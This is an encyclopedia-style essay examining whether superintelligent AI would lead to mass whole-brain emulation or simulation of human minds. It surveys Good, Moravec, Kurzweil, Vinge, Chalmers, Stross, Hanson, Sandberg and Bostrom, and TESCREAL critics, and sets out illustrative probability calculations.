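# Whether Superintelligent Machines Would Entail Mass Emulation of Human Minds

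## What superintelligence, brain emulation and simulated people are

Superintelligence is a machine intellect that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. It is far from obvious that the existence of such machines would lead people or the machines to copy human minds into computers, or simulate them there, in great numbers, though many writers on the subject assume it would.

The entailment claim is that superintelligence would bring mass emulation or simulation of human minds. The independence view is that either could happen without the other. On this view, superintelligent machines could exist while people remained ordinary mortals, or neuroscientists could copy millions of brains while work on AI stalled.

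A superintelligence would outdo the leading mathematicians at mathematics and the leading diplomats at negotiation. A chess program that beats every grandmaster is not superintelligent, because it can only play chess. An artificial general intelligence (AGI) has roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities, so one system could keep a firm's accounts, learn Portuguese and plan a wedding about as well as a capable person. Most writers expect superintelligence to arrive through an intelligence explosion, or singularity, which is a rapid rise to superintelligence as each generation of machines designs a more intelligent one. The philosopher David Chalmers describes the process this way in *The Singularity* (2010), and his description doesn't involve copies of human brains.

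A whole-brain emulation, or emulation, is a computer model of a particular brain, built from a scan and detailed enough to think and act as that brain would. An emulation of a retired pianist, for example, should know her repertoire and share her taste in music. Uploading means emulating a living or preserved person with the aim that the person lives on in the emulation. Emulating a donor's brain only to study epilepsy would not be uploading.

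"Simulated person" is a wider term that covers any computed human mind, whether engineers copied it from a real brain or generated it from scratch. An ancestor simulation, the subject of Nick Bostrom's simulation argument, is a simulation of past human history detailed enough to contain conscious people. Those people would be simulated persons even though nobody had scanned their brains. A digital mind is a computer system of any design that has subjective experience, so a conscious AI with nothing human about it would be a digital mind but not a simulated person.

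### How an emulation is supposed to be made

*Mind Uploading* (Chalmers, 2014) describes two ways of moving a mind out of its biological brain. Engineers could gradually replace parts of the brain, or scan the brain and load the result into a computer.

In the usual version of scan-and-load, technicians preserve a brain, cut it into extremely thin slices and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. The slicing destroys the brain. Software then follows every neuron from one image to the next and marks the synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes signals to another. The result is a connectome, a complete map of a brain's neurons and their connections. A human connectome would contain a hundred trillion connections, according to *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) by the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil.

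A connectome is like a wiring diagram that leaves out the values of the components, so it cannot be run as it stands. Modellers must still give each synapse a strength and each neuron a rule for turning input into output. Under the simplest rule, a model neuron multiplies each incoming signal by the strength of its synapse, adds up the results, and fires if the total passes a threshold. Living neurons also depend on their chemistry, much of which may not show up in the microscope images. Nobody knows how much of that chemistry a working emulation would need.

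The model also needs a body, real or virtual, because a human brain constantly processes sensory input and controls muscles. In his essay *Pigs in Cyberspace*, the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that fewer than 10¹⁵ bits would encode the equivalent of a human brain, and that a body and its immediate surroundings might take a thousand times more, for a total of about 10¹⁸ bits. He noted that an AI of equal intelligence could probably manage with less, since it would not need a simulated body to stay sane.

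Moravec also wrote the best-known account of gradual replacement. In *After Life*, adapted from his book *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec (1989) asks the reader to imagine being a patient, awake on an operating table next to an idle computer. A robot surgeon lays a hand full of microscopic instruments on the exposed brain. The instruments scan the top few millimetres and record the pulses passing among the neurons. The surgeon writes a program that models this layer, then adjusts the program until its signals nearly match those of the living tissue. While the patient holds down a button, electrodes replace the tissue's signals with the program's. A patient who notices no difference lets the surgeon make the connection permanent, remove the cells the program has replaced and start on the next layer. In the end the skull is empty, the old body dies, and the surgeon connects the program to a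 new body.

The story depends on the surgeon's "comprehensive understanding of human neural architecture", which nobody had in 1989 or has now.

### Three versions of Anna

Suppose a schoolteacher named Anna left forty years of letters and agreed to let technicians preserve her brain when she died. Her family could one day run three quite different programs.

The cheapest version is a chatbot trained on Anna's letters. This is a behavioural model, a program that predicts what a person would say or do without reproducing the workings of the brain. It reproduces Anna's turns of phrase and her opinions on school inspectors. If asked about an afternoon at a lake that she never wrote about, it will invent plausible details.

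Martine Rothblatt's *Virtually Human* presents Bina48, a talking robot that Rothblatt commissioned from Hanson Robotics. The robot draws on a "Mindfile" of multimedia data that Rothblatt's wife, Bina, created. Rothblatt's publisher describes Bina48 as a nascent "Mindclone" and a Mindfile as essentially a back-up copy of a mind. But a Mindfile is a record of what somebody has said, written and photographed, so a robot that talks from it is a behavioural model.

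An emulation of Anna would start from a scan of her brain instead. If the scan captured whatever physical structure stores memories, the emulation would remember the lake, because the program would reproduce the part of her brain that stored that afternoon. It could also learn Italian or change its mind about the inspectors, as Anna might have.

Suppose that engineers compute a brain in the same detail, neuron by neuron, but without a scan. They take the wiring from general knowledge of human brains and add a simulated childhood. The result is a simulated person, a man called Tomas who never lived. Inside the computer, he is the same kind of thing as the emulated Anna and differs only in his history.

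The emulated Anna counts as emulating a human mind on any reading of the phrase. Tomas is not an emulation in the strict sense, since there is no original for him to match, but he is a computed human mind, and the entailment claim covers him. The chatbot does not count, however lifelike it becomes. If it turned out to be conscious, it would be a digital mind that imitates Anna. A program that predicted Anna correctly in every possible situation is a harder case, because it might have to reproduce much of her thinking. Ordinary chatbots are far from that accurate, so a company could sell a million talking likenesses of dead relatives without emulating any human minds.

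### How the two ideas came together

The first published argument for an intelligence explosion did not involve emulation. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, which could do the same in turn, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century.

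Good wrote that the designers of an ultraintelligent machine would need to understand more about the human brain, or human thought, or both, and he expected the first such machine to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry". His own theory modified that of the psychologist Donald Hebb, who had proposed that groups of neurons that repeatedly fire together come to act as a unit. A designer can use such general knowledge of brains without copying anyone's memories or character. Good added that ultraintelligent machines would design all the later ones, on principles he did not try to guess, so even the loose resemblance to a brain might last only one generation.

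Moravec introduced the idea of copying human minds. In his account, though, intelligent machines come first, and nobody is scanned to make them. He compared the retina with computer-vision programs that do the same job, and estimated that matching it takes a billion instructions per second. He multiplied this by 10,000 to get ten trillion for the whole brain, and expected supercomputers to reach that power in a little over twenty years. The minds that run on such hardware would develop from robotics. Robots would first learn from success and trouble, then rehearse their actions in an internal simulation of the world, and around 2030 would begin to acquire reasoning abilities from the conventional AI industry.

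Moravec then turns to what people will want. He dislikes the prospect of living for aeons while ultra-intelligent machines explain their discoveries in baby-talk. He argues that genetic engineering will not close the gap, because neurons switch less than a thousand times a second, and that a brain transplanted into a robot body would keep its fixed intelligence. The remaining option is to move the mind out of the brain. In *Dualism Through Reductionism*, he more bluntly offers mind transfer as a solution to "the annoying certainty that we will be overtaken".

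The text that did much to join the two ideas links them through human ambition. Superintelligence gives people a motive to upload if they share Moravec's wish to keep up with the machines. He doesn't argue that most people would share it, or that the machines would have any use for uploaded minds. He also expected uploaded people to change. They would think a thousand times faster, keep spare copies in case of accidents, and trade memories until most of what anyone remembered had happened to someone else. An emulation, in the sense of a model that thinks as one particular brain would, is a temporary stage in this future.

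The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, gave the singularity its best-known statement, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He listed four ways to superhuman intelligence:

- computers that "wake up";
- large networks that wake up together with their users;
- links between people and computers so close that the users count as superhuman;
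- biological improvement of the human intellect.

Copying brains is not among them. Vinge knew *Mind Children* and cited it twice, both times on the subject of computer hardware.

His essay also gives a reason to think emulation is irrelevant. Vinge separated "weak superhumanity", a human-equivalent mind running very fast, from "strong superhumanity", a mind of a different order. He asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years of doggy living, would arrive at any human insight. An emulated person on fast hardware would be superhuman only in the weak sense, and Vinge thought strong superhumanity was the better guide to life after the singularity. Near the end he asked what will happen when "pieces of ego can be copied and merged", but he was describing strongly superhuman minds. He also imagined larger minds containing human-equivalent programs, some of them very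 human-like and abnormally devoted to one task. These programs are closer to Tomas than to Anna, because Vinge mentions no human originals.

Kurzweil defines the singularity as the culmination of a merger between biological thinking and technology, after which no distinction will remain between human and machine. By this definition, the singularity must involve human minds, so a superintelligence that arose apart from them would not count as the singularity.

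In Kurzweil's timetable, to "emulate human intelligence" means to match human abilities in general, as an AGI would. In 2005 he expected supercomputers to have the hardware for this by 2010. He expected effective software models of human intelligence by the mid-2020s and, by the end of the 2020s, machines that pass the Turing test, meaning that their written conversation is indistinguishable from a person's. In a question-and-answer text about *The Singularity Is Near*, he responds to the suggestion that people will by then just copy a human brain into a supercomputer. He prefers to say that by then we will fully understand the brain's methods.

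Kurzweil also wanted to copy particular people. His father died of a heart attack in 1970, when Kurzweil was twenty-two. According to *Machines of Loving Grace*, Kurzweil spent time after college thinking about how to bring back the dead. He reasoned that "a person is a mind file" and that the file has no backup. His 2000 article for *Psychology Today*, *Live forever, uploading the human brain, closer than you think*, describes a woman who calls a friend and reaches the upload of the man, who had died in an accident some weeks before. The article predicts that our own minds may be in computers "within 30 years".

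In *The Singularity is Nearer*, the 2024 sequel, Kurzweil still expects a machine to pass the Turing test by 2029 and the singularity to come around 2045. He expects people to connect the upper layers of the neocortex, the brain's outer sheet, to computers in the cloud during the 2030s, and this to have extended their minds many millions of times over by 2045. A person extended in this way still has a living brain and is not a copy of anyone. But the difference between merging and copying shrinks once most of a person's thinking runs on computers, because a computer can then store most of the person. The book's publisher asks who we will become if our minds can be "stored and duplicated", and the reviewer in Nautilus' *Ray Kurzweil Still Lives in Utopia* wonders who you are if a newly made body can receive your stored identity after a fatal accident.

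Journalists sometimes conflated the singularity with mind uploading. Live Science's *The Singularity Is Near: Mind Uploading by 2045?* reported on a New York congress where Kurzweil was among the speakers, and began with some futurists' belief that people would upload their minds by 2045. That year is Kurzweil's date for the singularity. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs his calculation, which rests largely on how much computing power money will buy, together with a guess at how much machine computation it would take to disrupt society. He did not base the date on brain scanning, so it is not a forecast of when the first emulation will exist.

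Later writers used this combined picture in different ways. The economist Robin Hanson analyzed an economy staffed by emulated workers, while the novelist Charles Stross addressed superintelligence, uploading and simulated worlds together in an essay against the singularity.

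## What it would mean for superintelligence to entail mass emulation

Writers who discuss superintelligence and emulation together rarely explain how closely they think the two are connected, and "entail" can mean several things. A dog owner necessarily owns an animal, because dogs are animals. A dog owner almost certainly owns a lead too, although the meaning of "dog" doesn't guarantee it. Dog owners are also more likely than their neighbours to own waterproof boots, but many have none.

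The entailment claim could assert a link of any of these strengths. Let P(M | S) stand for the probability of mass emulation if superintelligence exists, and P(M | not S) for its probability if superintelligence does not exist. The possible readings are then:

- logical necessity: superintelligence without mass emulation would be a contradiction, so P(M | S) is exactly 1;
- causal near-certainty: superintelligence would almost always lead to mass emulation, so P(M | S) is close to 1, say 0.95 or more;
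- raised probability: mass emulation is likelier with superintelligence than without it, so P(M | S) is greater than P(M | not S).

Superintelligence does not logically entail mass emulation, because its definition includes nothing about copying human minds. Kurzweil's singularity does involve human minds, since he defines it as a merger of humans and machines, but only because of how he chose to define the word.

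Two claims can be logically independent and still go together in practice. For example, Chalmers distinguishes the intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion", in which faster processors let machine designers produce even faster ones sooner. He calls the two "logically independent", since either could happen alone, but notes that they work particularly well together. Suppose a machine needs two years to design a successor that is twice as fast and 10 per cent more intelligent, and each successor does the same. The next design takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and the infinite series would take four years in total. Physical limits would stop the series at some point, as Chalmers says, but the combination would still go much further than either process alone.

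Defenders of the independence view and of the entailment claim may both be right, because they are making different claims. The former deny that superintelligence logically requires mass emulation, since a machine could be brilliant without anybody ever scanning a brain. The latter argue that superintelligence would almost certainly lead to mass emulation, since somebody will surely want to upload once machines can build nearly anything. The word "independent" adds to the confusion because statisticians use it to mean that P(M | S) and P(M | not S) are equal. Showing that superintelligence and mass emulation could each happen without the other does not show that these probabilities are equal. The two sides still disagree about how high P(M | S) is.

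### Four possible worlds

In *I am the very model of a Singularitarian*, the novelist Karl Schroeder (2011) explains that people who practise foresight prepare for surprises by writing scenarios, commonly in sets of four using a two-by-two grid. He calls the opposite of a scenario the "default future", which everybody assumes is going to happen. For many readers of Moravec and Kurzweil, the default future is superintelligence with uploading. A two-by-two grid would also include superintelligence without uploading, uploading without superintelligence, and neither.

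Superintelligence with mass emulation is easy to imagine. Chalmers sees four possible outcomes for people in a world with greater-than-human machines: extinction, isolation, inferiority and integration. Integration means people become superintelligent too, either by enhancing their brains or by having them emulated and then enhancing the emulations. Machines designed to value human enhancement might bring this about. For instance, one might invent a safe brain scanner, and two billion people might use it within a generation.

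Most versions of Chalmers's other outcomes are worlds with superintelligence and no mass emulation. If a powerful machine valued scientific progress and was neutral about human existence, he would not expect people to survive in the long run. In a gentler version, the machines cure cancer and manage the electricity supply, but the law forbids brain scanning, so people live to 110 and then die. Under isolation, Chalmers allows that people might end up in a virtual world of their own, which would count as mass emulation if they entered it as uploads but not if they wore headsets.

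Mass emulation without superintelligence is also coherent. Chalmers calls a method of making AI "extendible" if engineers can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems, and he doubts that brain emulation qualifies. Beyond a certain point, making an emulation of a tax lawyer more accurate doesn't make it more intelligent. A firm could run ten million copies of the lawyer without producing an idea beyond human reach. But Chalmers also expects that emulations on fast hardware, or in large clusters, could greatly speed up the search for greater-than-human AI. Something would therefore probably have to prevent superintelligence in this world, such as a ban on AI research that the emulations themselves enforced.

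Charles Stross predicts a world with neither superintelligence nor mass emulation, at least for a long time. In his 2011 essay *Three arguments against the singularity*, he expects no explosion of machine intelligence, fast or slow. He expects machines to become increasingly attentive to people's needs, with "the intelligence of the serving hand rather than the commanding brain".

### The premises and what could defeat them

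Superintelligence would bring mass emulation only if four conditions all held. Emulating or generating human minds must become feasible, those with the power to forbid it must permit it, someone must have a motive to run human minds, and they must run very many of them.

The premise about motive is easier to satisfy than it looks, because any one of several motives is enough. An employer might want cheap staff, a research institute might want subjects for its experiments, and a dying woman might want to go on living. There could also be many emulated minds even if few people wanted emulation, because a program is easy to copy. If ten volunteers agreed to a scan and a company ran a hundred million copies of each, there would be a billion emulated people.

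Chalmers calls the things that could prevent this "defeaters", and he attaches the phrase "absent defeaters" to every premise of his argument for superintelligence. A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. Situational defeaters include catastrophes, such as a nuclear war, and shortages of resources. Motivational defeaters include lack of interest and active prevention. Chalmers does not define a defeater as anything that would stop the singularity, because it would then be almost trivial to conclude that the singularity will come absent defeaters. He relies on the modest principle that people will do something if they are able to, want to enough and are in reasonably favourable circumstances.

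An emulated person is a created intelligent system, so the same defeaters apply. Chalmers admits that the line between bad circumstances and missing capacity is blurry. A shortage of computers could count either against the feasibility of emulation or as a situational defeater, and a careful forecaster will count it only once.

Chalmers thinks the most likely defeaters of the intelligence explosion are motivational. He considers the reply that a single greater-than-human machine that strongly valued making its own successors might be enough to bring superintelligence about. He accepts this if the machine is the first of its kind, but adds that otherwise existing machines might hold it back. The same reasoning applies to emulation. One owner of enough computers could run a billion human minds while everyone else ignored the idea, so lack of interest would have to be almost universal to prevent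 mass emulation, and only prohibition would stop such an owner.

Would governments prohibit mass emulation? Chalmers asked cadets and staff at the West Point military academy a similar question about AI. They agreed that the United States would not try to prevent greater-than-human AI, because a foreign power would then be more likely to build it first. The singularity advocate Michael Anissimov, quoted in a New Atlantis article about his response to Stross, was sure that regulation would fail: "If one country shuts us down, we go to another country."

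These arguments are weaker for emulation. A government that fears falling behind has a reason to allow emulated engineers or soldiers only if they would give it an advantage. Once it has superintelligent machines, human copies might add little, and it could ban them without losing much. The machines could also help enforce the ban. Superintelligence might therefore make emulation both much more feasible and easier to forbid.

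### A worked example

The figures in this example are illustrative. They show how the premises combine and are not estimates of anything.

Suppose that superintelligence exists, and that the probability of emulation being both feasible and permitted is 0.8. Suppose also that three motives could each be strong enough to lead somebody to run very many minds, with probability 0.3 for the wish to survive by uploading, 0.4 for the wish to use simulated people for research, and 0.3 for the wish for emulated workers. If the motives are independent, the probability that none is strong enough is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.7, or about 0.29. The probability that at least one is strong enough is therefore about 0.71, and multiplying by 0.8 gives about 0.56 for mass emulation.

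Now suppose that without superintelligence the probability of mass emulation would be only 0.05, because human scientists working alone would probably not get far enough. Superintelligence then makes mass emulation about eleven times as likely, but even with superintelligence there is a 44 per cent chance that it never happens. Mass emulation therefore depends strongly on superintelligence, but superintelligence does not entail it unless "entail" only means "raise the probability of".

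The inference from mass emulation to superintelligence is stronger than the reverse. If superintelligence has a probability of 50 per cent, the probability of both is 28 per cent, of superintelligence alone 22 per cent, of mass emulation alone 2.5 per cent, and of neither 47.5 per cent. Learning only that mass emulation will happen would then raise the probability of superintelligence from 50 to 92 per cent, whereas learning only that superintelligence will happen would raise the probability of mass emulation to just 56 per cent.

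The assumption that the motives are independent is doubtful. All three might depend on whether the people or machines that control the computers have any use for human minds. Suppose there is an even chance that they do, in which case the motives have probabilities of 0.6, 0.8 and 0.6, and that otherwise all three are absent. Each motive is then as likely overall as before, but the motives tend to appear together, so the chance of having at least one falls to 0.48. The table compares this with the extreme cases.

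| How the three motives are related | At least one is present | Mass emulation |
|---|---|---|
| No two ever occur together | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Independent | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| All depend on one even chance | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| The weaker ones occur only alongside the strongest | 0.40 | 0.32 |

So a long list of motives adds less support if they all rest on the same assumption. Even many unrelated motives could not raise the result above 0.8, because no motive helps if emulation is impossible or forbidden.

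Michael Nielsen similarly assigns probabilities to steps in the argument for the singularity in *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?* He believes a reasonable person would give the first step, which concerns artificial intelligence, a probability between 0.1 and 0.9, and that 0.01 would show serious overconfidence. Near-certainty about mass emulation requires a similar degree of confidence that the four premises are true. Giving each premise a probability of 0.9 yields only 0.66 for the conclusion. To reach 0.95, the four would have to average almost 0.99.

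Multiplying the probabilities of the premises can give too low a figure if each is estimated separately, because each estimate should assume that the earlier premises are true. For example, if emulation were feasible and permitted, the most likely reason for the permission might be that employers had lobbied for it, in which case a motive would be nearly certain.

### Stross's three targets

Stross wrote his essay to correct readers who took him for a believer in the singularity because of his novel *Accelerando*. He summarized his position as "Santa Claus doesn't exist." He objects to superintelligent AI, uploading and the simulation argument on different grounds, but does not claim to prove any of them impossible.

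He expects superintelligence to be developed from human-equivalent AI, which he doubts anyone will build. Human intelligence evolved because it helped primates survive, and many of the traits that came with it would be unwelcome in a product. He argues that people want a car that drives itself, but not one that disputes the destination. Conscious software would also raise the question of whether switching it off is murder, and societies might restrict research on it as they restrict research on human embryos. He borrows from Schroeder the idea of an AI whose sense of self is fixed on the person it serves. Such an AI would have no desire to improve itself.

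Stross thinks that only a crude dualist would call uploading obviously impossible. He expects it to start a religious war, because a mind that runs on a computer seems to refute the belief in an immortal soul. He quotes Moravec's *Pigs in Cyberspace*, which compares an uploaded human among streamlined AIs to someone in a diving suit among acrobatic dolphins. He suspects that the body and its interactions with its surroundings will be the hardest thing to reproduce. He considers the simulation argument, which holds that we may be living in an ancestor simulation, impossible to test from the inside. He suspects that anyone able to run such a simulation would have little interest in ancestors as primitive as us.

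Most of these objections concern what people will want or allow, which makes them motivational defeaters in Chalmers's terms. Stross says much less about whether the technology could work. The objections are vulnerable because a few people may be enthusiastic even if most are not. One reader who believed in an immortal soul also disputed the religious war, replying that Christianity has no fundamental problem with self-aware beings that lack souls, and that people had long discussed the idea in connection with dwarfs and other mythical creatures.

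Robin Hanson replied in a blog post, *Stross on Singularity*, that the essay was "strong on emotion, but weak on argument". He thought most thoughtful singularity enthusiasts would accept much of it. They too expect designers to leave human failings out of AI where they can, unmodified uploads to be uncompetitive in the long run, and only a tiny fraction of our descendants to want to simulate us. He thought Stross had left the important questions open: whether uploads would arrive before powerful hand-coded AI, how long nearly unmodified uploads would dominate, and how many descendants that tiny fraction would be if the total were vast. If one in a million of a trillion descendants ran a simulation containing ten thousand people, there would be ten billion simulated people, more than are alive today.

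Hanson's point about small fractions seems right, and it weakens any argument that mass emulation will fail for lack of interest. But it doesn't show that the fraction is above zero, or that the descendants who care will be free to act.

Stross's first argument looks weaker now than when he made it. He doubted that anyone would pay for a machine with the full range of human abilities, but *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from DAIR, the research institute that computer scientist Timnit Gebru founded, describes big technology companies as "throwing money" at that goal. This doesn't affect his doubts about uploading and ancestor simulations. A reader can now reject the first argument and keep the other two, which would be impossible if superintelligence and emulation were a single idea.

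### Why the claims travel together

The simulation argument is no reason to expect superintelligent machines soon. It makes sense for Stross to include it in his essay if he was really arguing against a group of people who tended to believe all three claims, and there are two good explanations for why such a group exists.

One link between superintelligence and emulation is a shared premise, that minds are computations or at least that brains are machines. Chalmers uses it to argue for human-level AI: the brain is a machine, people will be able to emulate it, and the emulation will be an AI. Anyone persuaded by this argument already believes that emulation is feasible. Ozy Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, finds a similar assumption behind Silicon Valley's debates about AI, "that human minds aren't special or unique".

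But one of the two claims needs a stronger version of the premise than the other. Superintelligence requires only that machines behave intelligently, and Chalmers measures intelligence wholly by behaviour for this part of his argument, so he can set aside the objection of the philosophers John Searle and Ned Block that an emulation of a brain might have no mind. People who hope to survive by uploading still have to answer it. Someone who agrees with Searle can consistently expect superintelligent machines while believing that no upload would have a mind.

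The shared premise gives superintelligence a second way to raise the probability of mass emulation. Besides helping to build the scanners, superintelligent machines would be evidence that computers can do what brains do. The strength of that evidence depends on their design. A machine that learned from text and computer code would show that software can do intellectual work, but would reveal little about whether a scan can capture a person's memories.

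The other explanation is a shared movement. Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL for a group of overlapping ideologies: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to use technology to enhance human beings radically, and longtermists give great weight to the effects of our actions on the far future. In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, the transcript of a public conversation between the two critics, Torres describes transhumanism as the backbone of TESCREAL. The main example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who has links to nearly every group on the list. According to Torres, those who expect AI to kill everyone and those who want to speed up its development differ mainly over the odds of disaster, and they share a vision of the future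 in which people become digital, live forever and settle space.

Torres (2025), in *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, nevertheless distinguishes two ways in which digital beings might replace our species: people could upload themselves, or build autonomous AIs that are entirely separate from us. Torres calls the two "not mutually exclusive", as a defender of the independence view would.

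Elsewhere Torres conflates the two. *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who contrasts giving scientists time to make superintelligence safe with banning it forever. Torres takes this to mean that superintelligence should transform willing people into "digital super-beings", though the quoted passage doesn't mention uploading. Torres also writes that approximately none of the world's 8.3 billion people want superintelligence or any other digital successor to take over, and that the vast majority don't want to become uploaded minds. The first figure is rhetorical. If Torres is broadly right about what people want, a ban on emulation is more likely, but the public's reluctance would not stop a company from copying a few volunteers.

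In a reply to Torres, Brennan grants that the concept of TESCREAL can help outsiders see the assumptions that people in Silicon Valley share, much as a medieval peasant would notice that Republicans and Democrats agree on voting and free speech. But Brennan objects that Torres treats anyone who holds one TESCREAL belief as holding all the others. An effective altruist may well worry about advanced AI and have no interest in transhumanism.

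Stross met a similar objection when he followed his essay with another that traced singularitarian thinking to Nikolai Fyodorov, a nineteenth-century Russian Orthodox teacher and librarian. In the LessWrong discussion *[LINK] Charlie Stross*, one participant asked whether this was more than guilt by association. Another asked whether all geometers must be vegetarians because Pythagoras was. The objection is fair, because a common ancestry explains why the same people hold two beliefs but not whether one would make the other come true.

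Still, the movement could matter more directly if its members decide what the first superintelligent machines work on. Torres reports that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, signed up with a startup called Nectome to have his brain preserved for uploading. A company whose leader wants to be uploaded is more likely than most to have its machines work on brain scanning. The investor Peter Thiel also hopes for immortality, but he told the *New York Times* that he would rather keep his body. Someone with that preference might have the machines work on ageing instead.

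## Whether superintelligence must be reached by copying brains

The most direct defense of the entailment claim is that engineers can reach superintelligence only by emulating human brains. Emulated people would then exist before any superintelligent machine, whatever the machines or their owners later did. Hanson describes an economy of emulated workers in a future of this kind, where emulation arrives before other forms of advanced AI.

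Even then, only a few people might be emulated. A laboratory could emulate one volunteer's brain for a year, learn how it reasons, and build a superintelligent machine on the same principles. The argument implies mass emulation only if reaching superintelligence requires many emulated people, for example as research staff.

### Chalmers's emulation argument

Chalmers uses emulation to argue that AI is coming, where "AI" means a system at least as intelligent as an average person. His argument has three premises:

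1. The human brain is a machine.
2. People will have the capacity to emulate this machine before long.
3. If they emulate it, there will be AI.

He concludes that, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long, by which he means within centuries.

Chalmers defines a machine as a complex system of parts that obey laws and interact in lawful ways. Every other organ seems to fit this definition, and he sees no reason why the brain should be an exception. The philosopher J. R. Lucas used Gödel's theorem, a result about the limits of formal proof, to argue that people are more sophisticated than any machine. Hubert Dreyfus and Roger Penrose argued that no computer could emulate human thought. Chalmers answers that an AI need not be a conventional computer. If the brain uses quantum processes that no algorithm captures, as Penrose believes, engineers could build devices that use them too. Chalmers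 takes more seriously the possibility that a nonphysical mind influences the brain. He thinks there is little evidence for this but doesn't consider the question entirely settled.

Chalmers supports the second premise by arguing that a computer can simulate the smallest physical processes to any desired accuracy, and so can emulate any machine by simulating its smallest parts. This is the weakest step because it ignores how much computation the simulation would need. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) base the idea of emulation on a similar principle in *Whole Brain Emulation*, and they concede that it does not show the computation to be feasible. Chalmers also appeals to the steady progress of neuroscience, which could advance a great deal in the centuries he allows.

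The third premise is nearly true by definition, because Chalmers measures intelligence by behaviour and an emulation reproduces the brain's approximate patterns of behaviour. An emulation of an ordinary person therefore counts as AI.

If the premises of the emulation argument are true, AI is possible, but it need not come from emulation. Chalmers writes that his arguments "do not tell us how AI will first be attained". He offers a companion argument from evolution: a blind process produced human intelligence, so people, who can plan, should be able to produce it too. It would be as odd to conclude from the emulation argument that engineers must copy brains as to conclude from this one that they must rerun evolution. Chalmers lists four routes to AI (emulation, artificial evolution, machine learning and writing the program by hand) and doubts only the last.

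Emulation looks even less promising as a way of going beyond human intelligence, since Chalmers doubts that improving the method would produce more intelligent systems. He compares it with sexual reproduction, the current standard method of making human-level intelligence, and notes that doing it better would not produce geniuses. With machine learning, by contrast, engineers can improve the learning algorithm or prolong the training. Emulations might still help, because researchers could alter them to make them more intelligent or study them to find out how thinking works. But Chalmers concludes that some other method would have to supplement emulation.

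### Why emulation looked like the easier road

In 2008 it was reasonable to think that emulation was at least a more predictable project than AI. Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap grew out of a workshop in Oxford in May 2007, where specialists in neuroscience, brain scanning and computing discussed what emulation would require and set aside philosophical questions. Sandberg and Bostrom argued that emulation had a well-defined goal that engineers could apparently reach by extending existing technology, whereas for AI nobody had "any clear metric of how far we are from success".

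They also hoped that emulation would spare researchers the work of understanding the mind. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest that modellers need only a database of the brain's low-level parts and the local rules by which those parts change from moment to moment. Modellers might acquire all of this and still not know how the parts produce intelligence.

The roadmap includes a formal account of what such a copy must get right. Suppose that a brain is in state x(t) at time t, receives input I, and produces output O(t). One rule, f, determines its next state, and another, g, determines its output:

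x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)) and O(t) = g(x(t)).

A program simulates the brain if it starts in nearly the same state and then gives the same outputs for the same inputs, within some tolerance. It emulates the brain only if its internal rule also matches the brain's rule, f, when each state of the program is paired with a state of the brain. A chatbot that happened to give all of Anna's answers by some other method would simulate her but not emulate her. Sandberg and Bostrom admit that the strict standard is too high for brains. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so tiny differences at the start grow until the copy and the original diverge. They suggest accepting a model whose errors are smaller than the brain's own noise.

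Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish a "mind emulation", which is accurate enough to produce the effects of a mind, from a "person emulation", which reproduces one particular mind. Someone who wants to be uploaded needs a person emulation, but an engineer who only wants AI could settle for less. According to *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, an online discussion guide to Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom allowed that a rough copy might be humanlike without being a copy of any particular person, and that an AI built on just a few insights from neuroscience might be very unlike a human. He and Sandberg had already expected partial results from emulation research to be useful in AI. A project that set out to emulate a brain might therefore produce an AI first and never emulate a particular person.

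The neuroscientist Randal Koene, who took part in the Oxford workshop, came closer to saying that there was no alternative to emulation. In *Embracing competitive developments*, he argues that a thinking being can survive competition only if its system of rewards keeps it interested in surviving. A being that can rewrite its own rewards may lose any fixed purpose and become passive, destroy itself or lose to rivals. He infers that truly general superintelligent AI may be impossible to develop. In his view, emulation is "the most conservative approach" because it starts from minds that already work and lets researchers modify them cautiously.

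Koene's argument weakens the case for emulation as a route to superintelligence at least as much as it supports it. He also suspects that human intelligence is so finely balanced that most modifications would endanger it, and an emulated person would need a great many of them to become superintelligent. His real aim is for human minds to survive in some form other than a brain, which doesn't require emulation to lead to anything more intelligent.

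More recently, supporters have recommended emulation for its safety. Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) presents it as a possible source of software intelligence that would share human values simply because it was based on human brains. The institute, which promotes research on emerging technologies, knew of no comprehensive evaluation of emulation since the 2008 roadmap. A group at Carboncopies, an organization with which Koene has been affiliated, is working on a revised version of the roadmap. If the safety argument is right, people have a reason to prefer emulation, but they would still have to hold back machine learning long enough to develop it.

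### Mandelbaum's objection

The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum doubts that emulation ever had the advantage claimed for it. In *Everything and More* (2022), he considers the mass-emulation version of the plan, in which engineers cheaply copy human-level minds, run an enormous number of them, and set them to work on the breakthroughs that lead to superintelligence. He grants for the sake of argument that the mind is physical, then asks how much of the brain the engineers would have to copy.

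A connectome leaves out neuromodulators, chemicals such as serotonin and dopamine that change how neurons behave. They can silence a whole circuit or alter its rhythm. In the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons, they can affect every neuron and synapse. Biologists mapped the worm's connectome in 1986, but Mandelbaum reports that they still have little idea what its individual connections do. In people, a drug can quickly bring on sleep or excitement, probably without changing the connectome, so the wiring alone cannot determine a person's state of mind.

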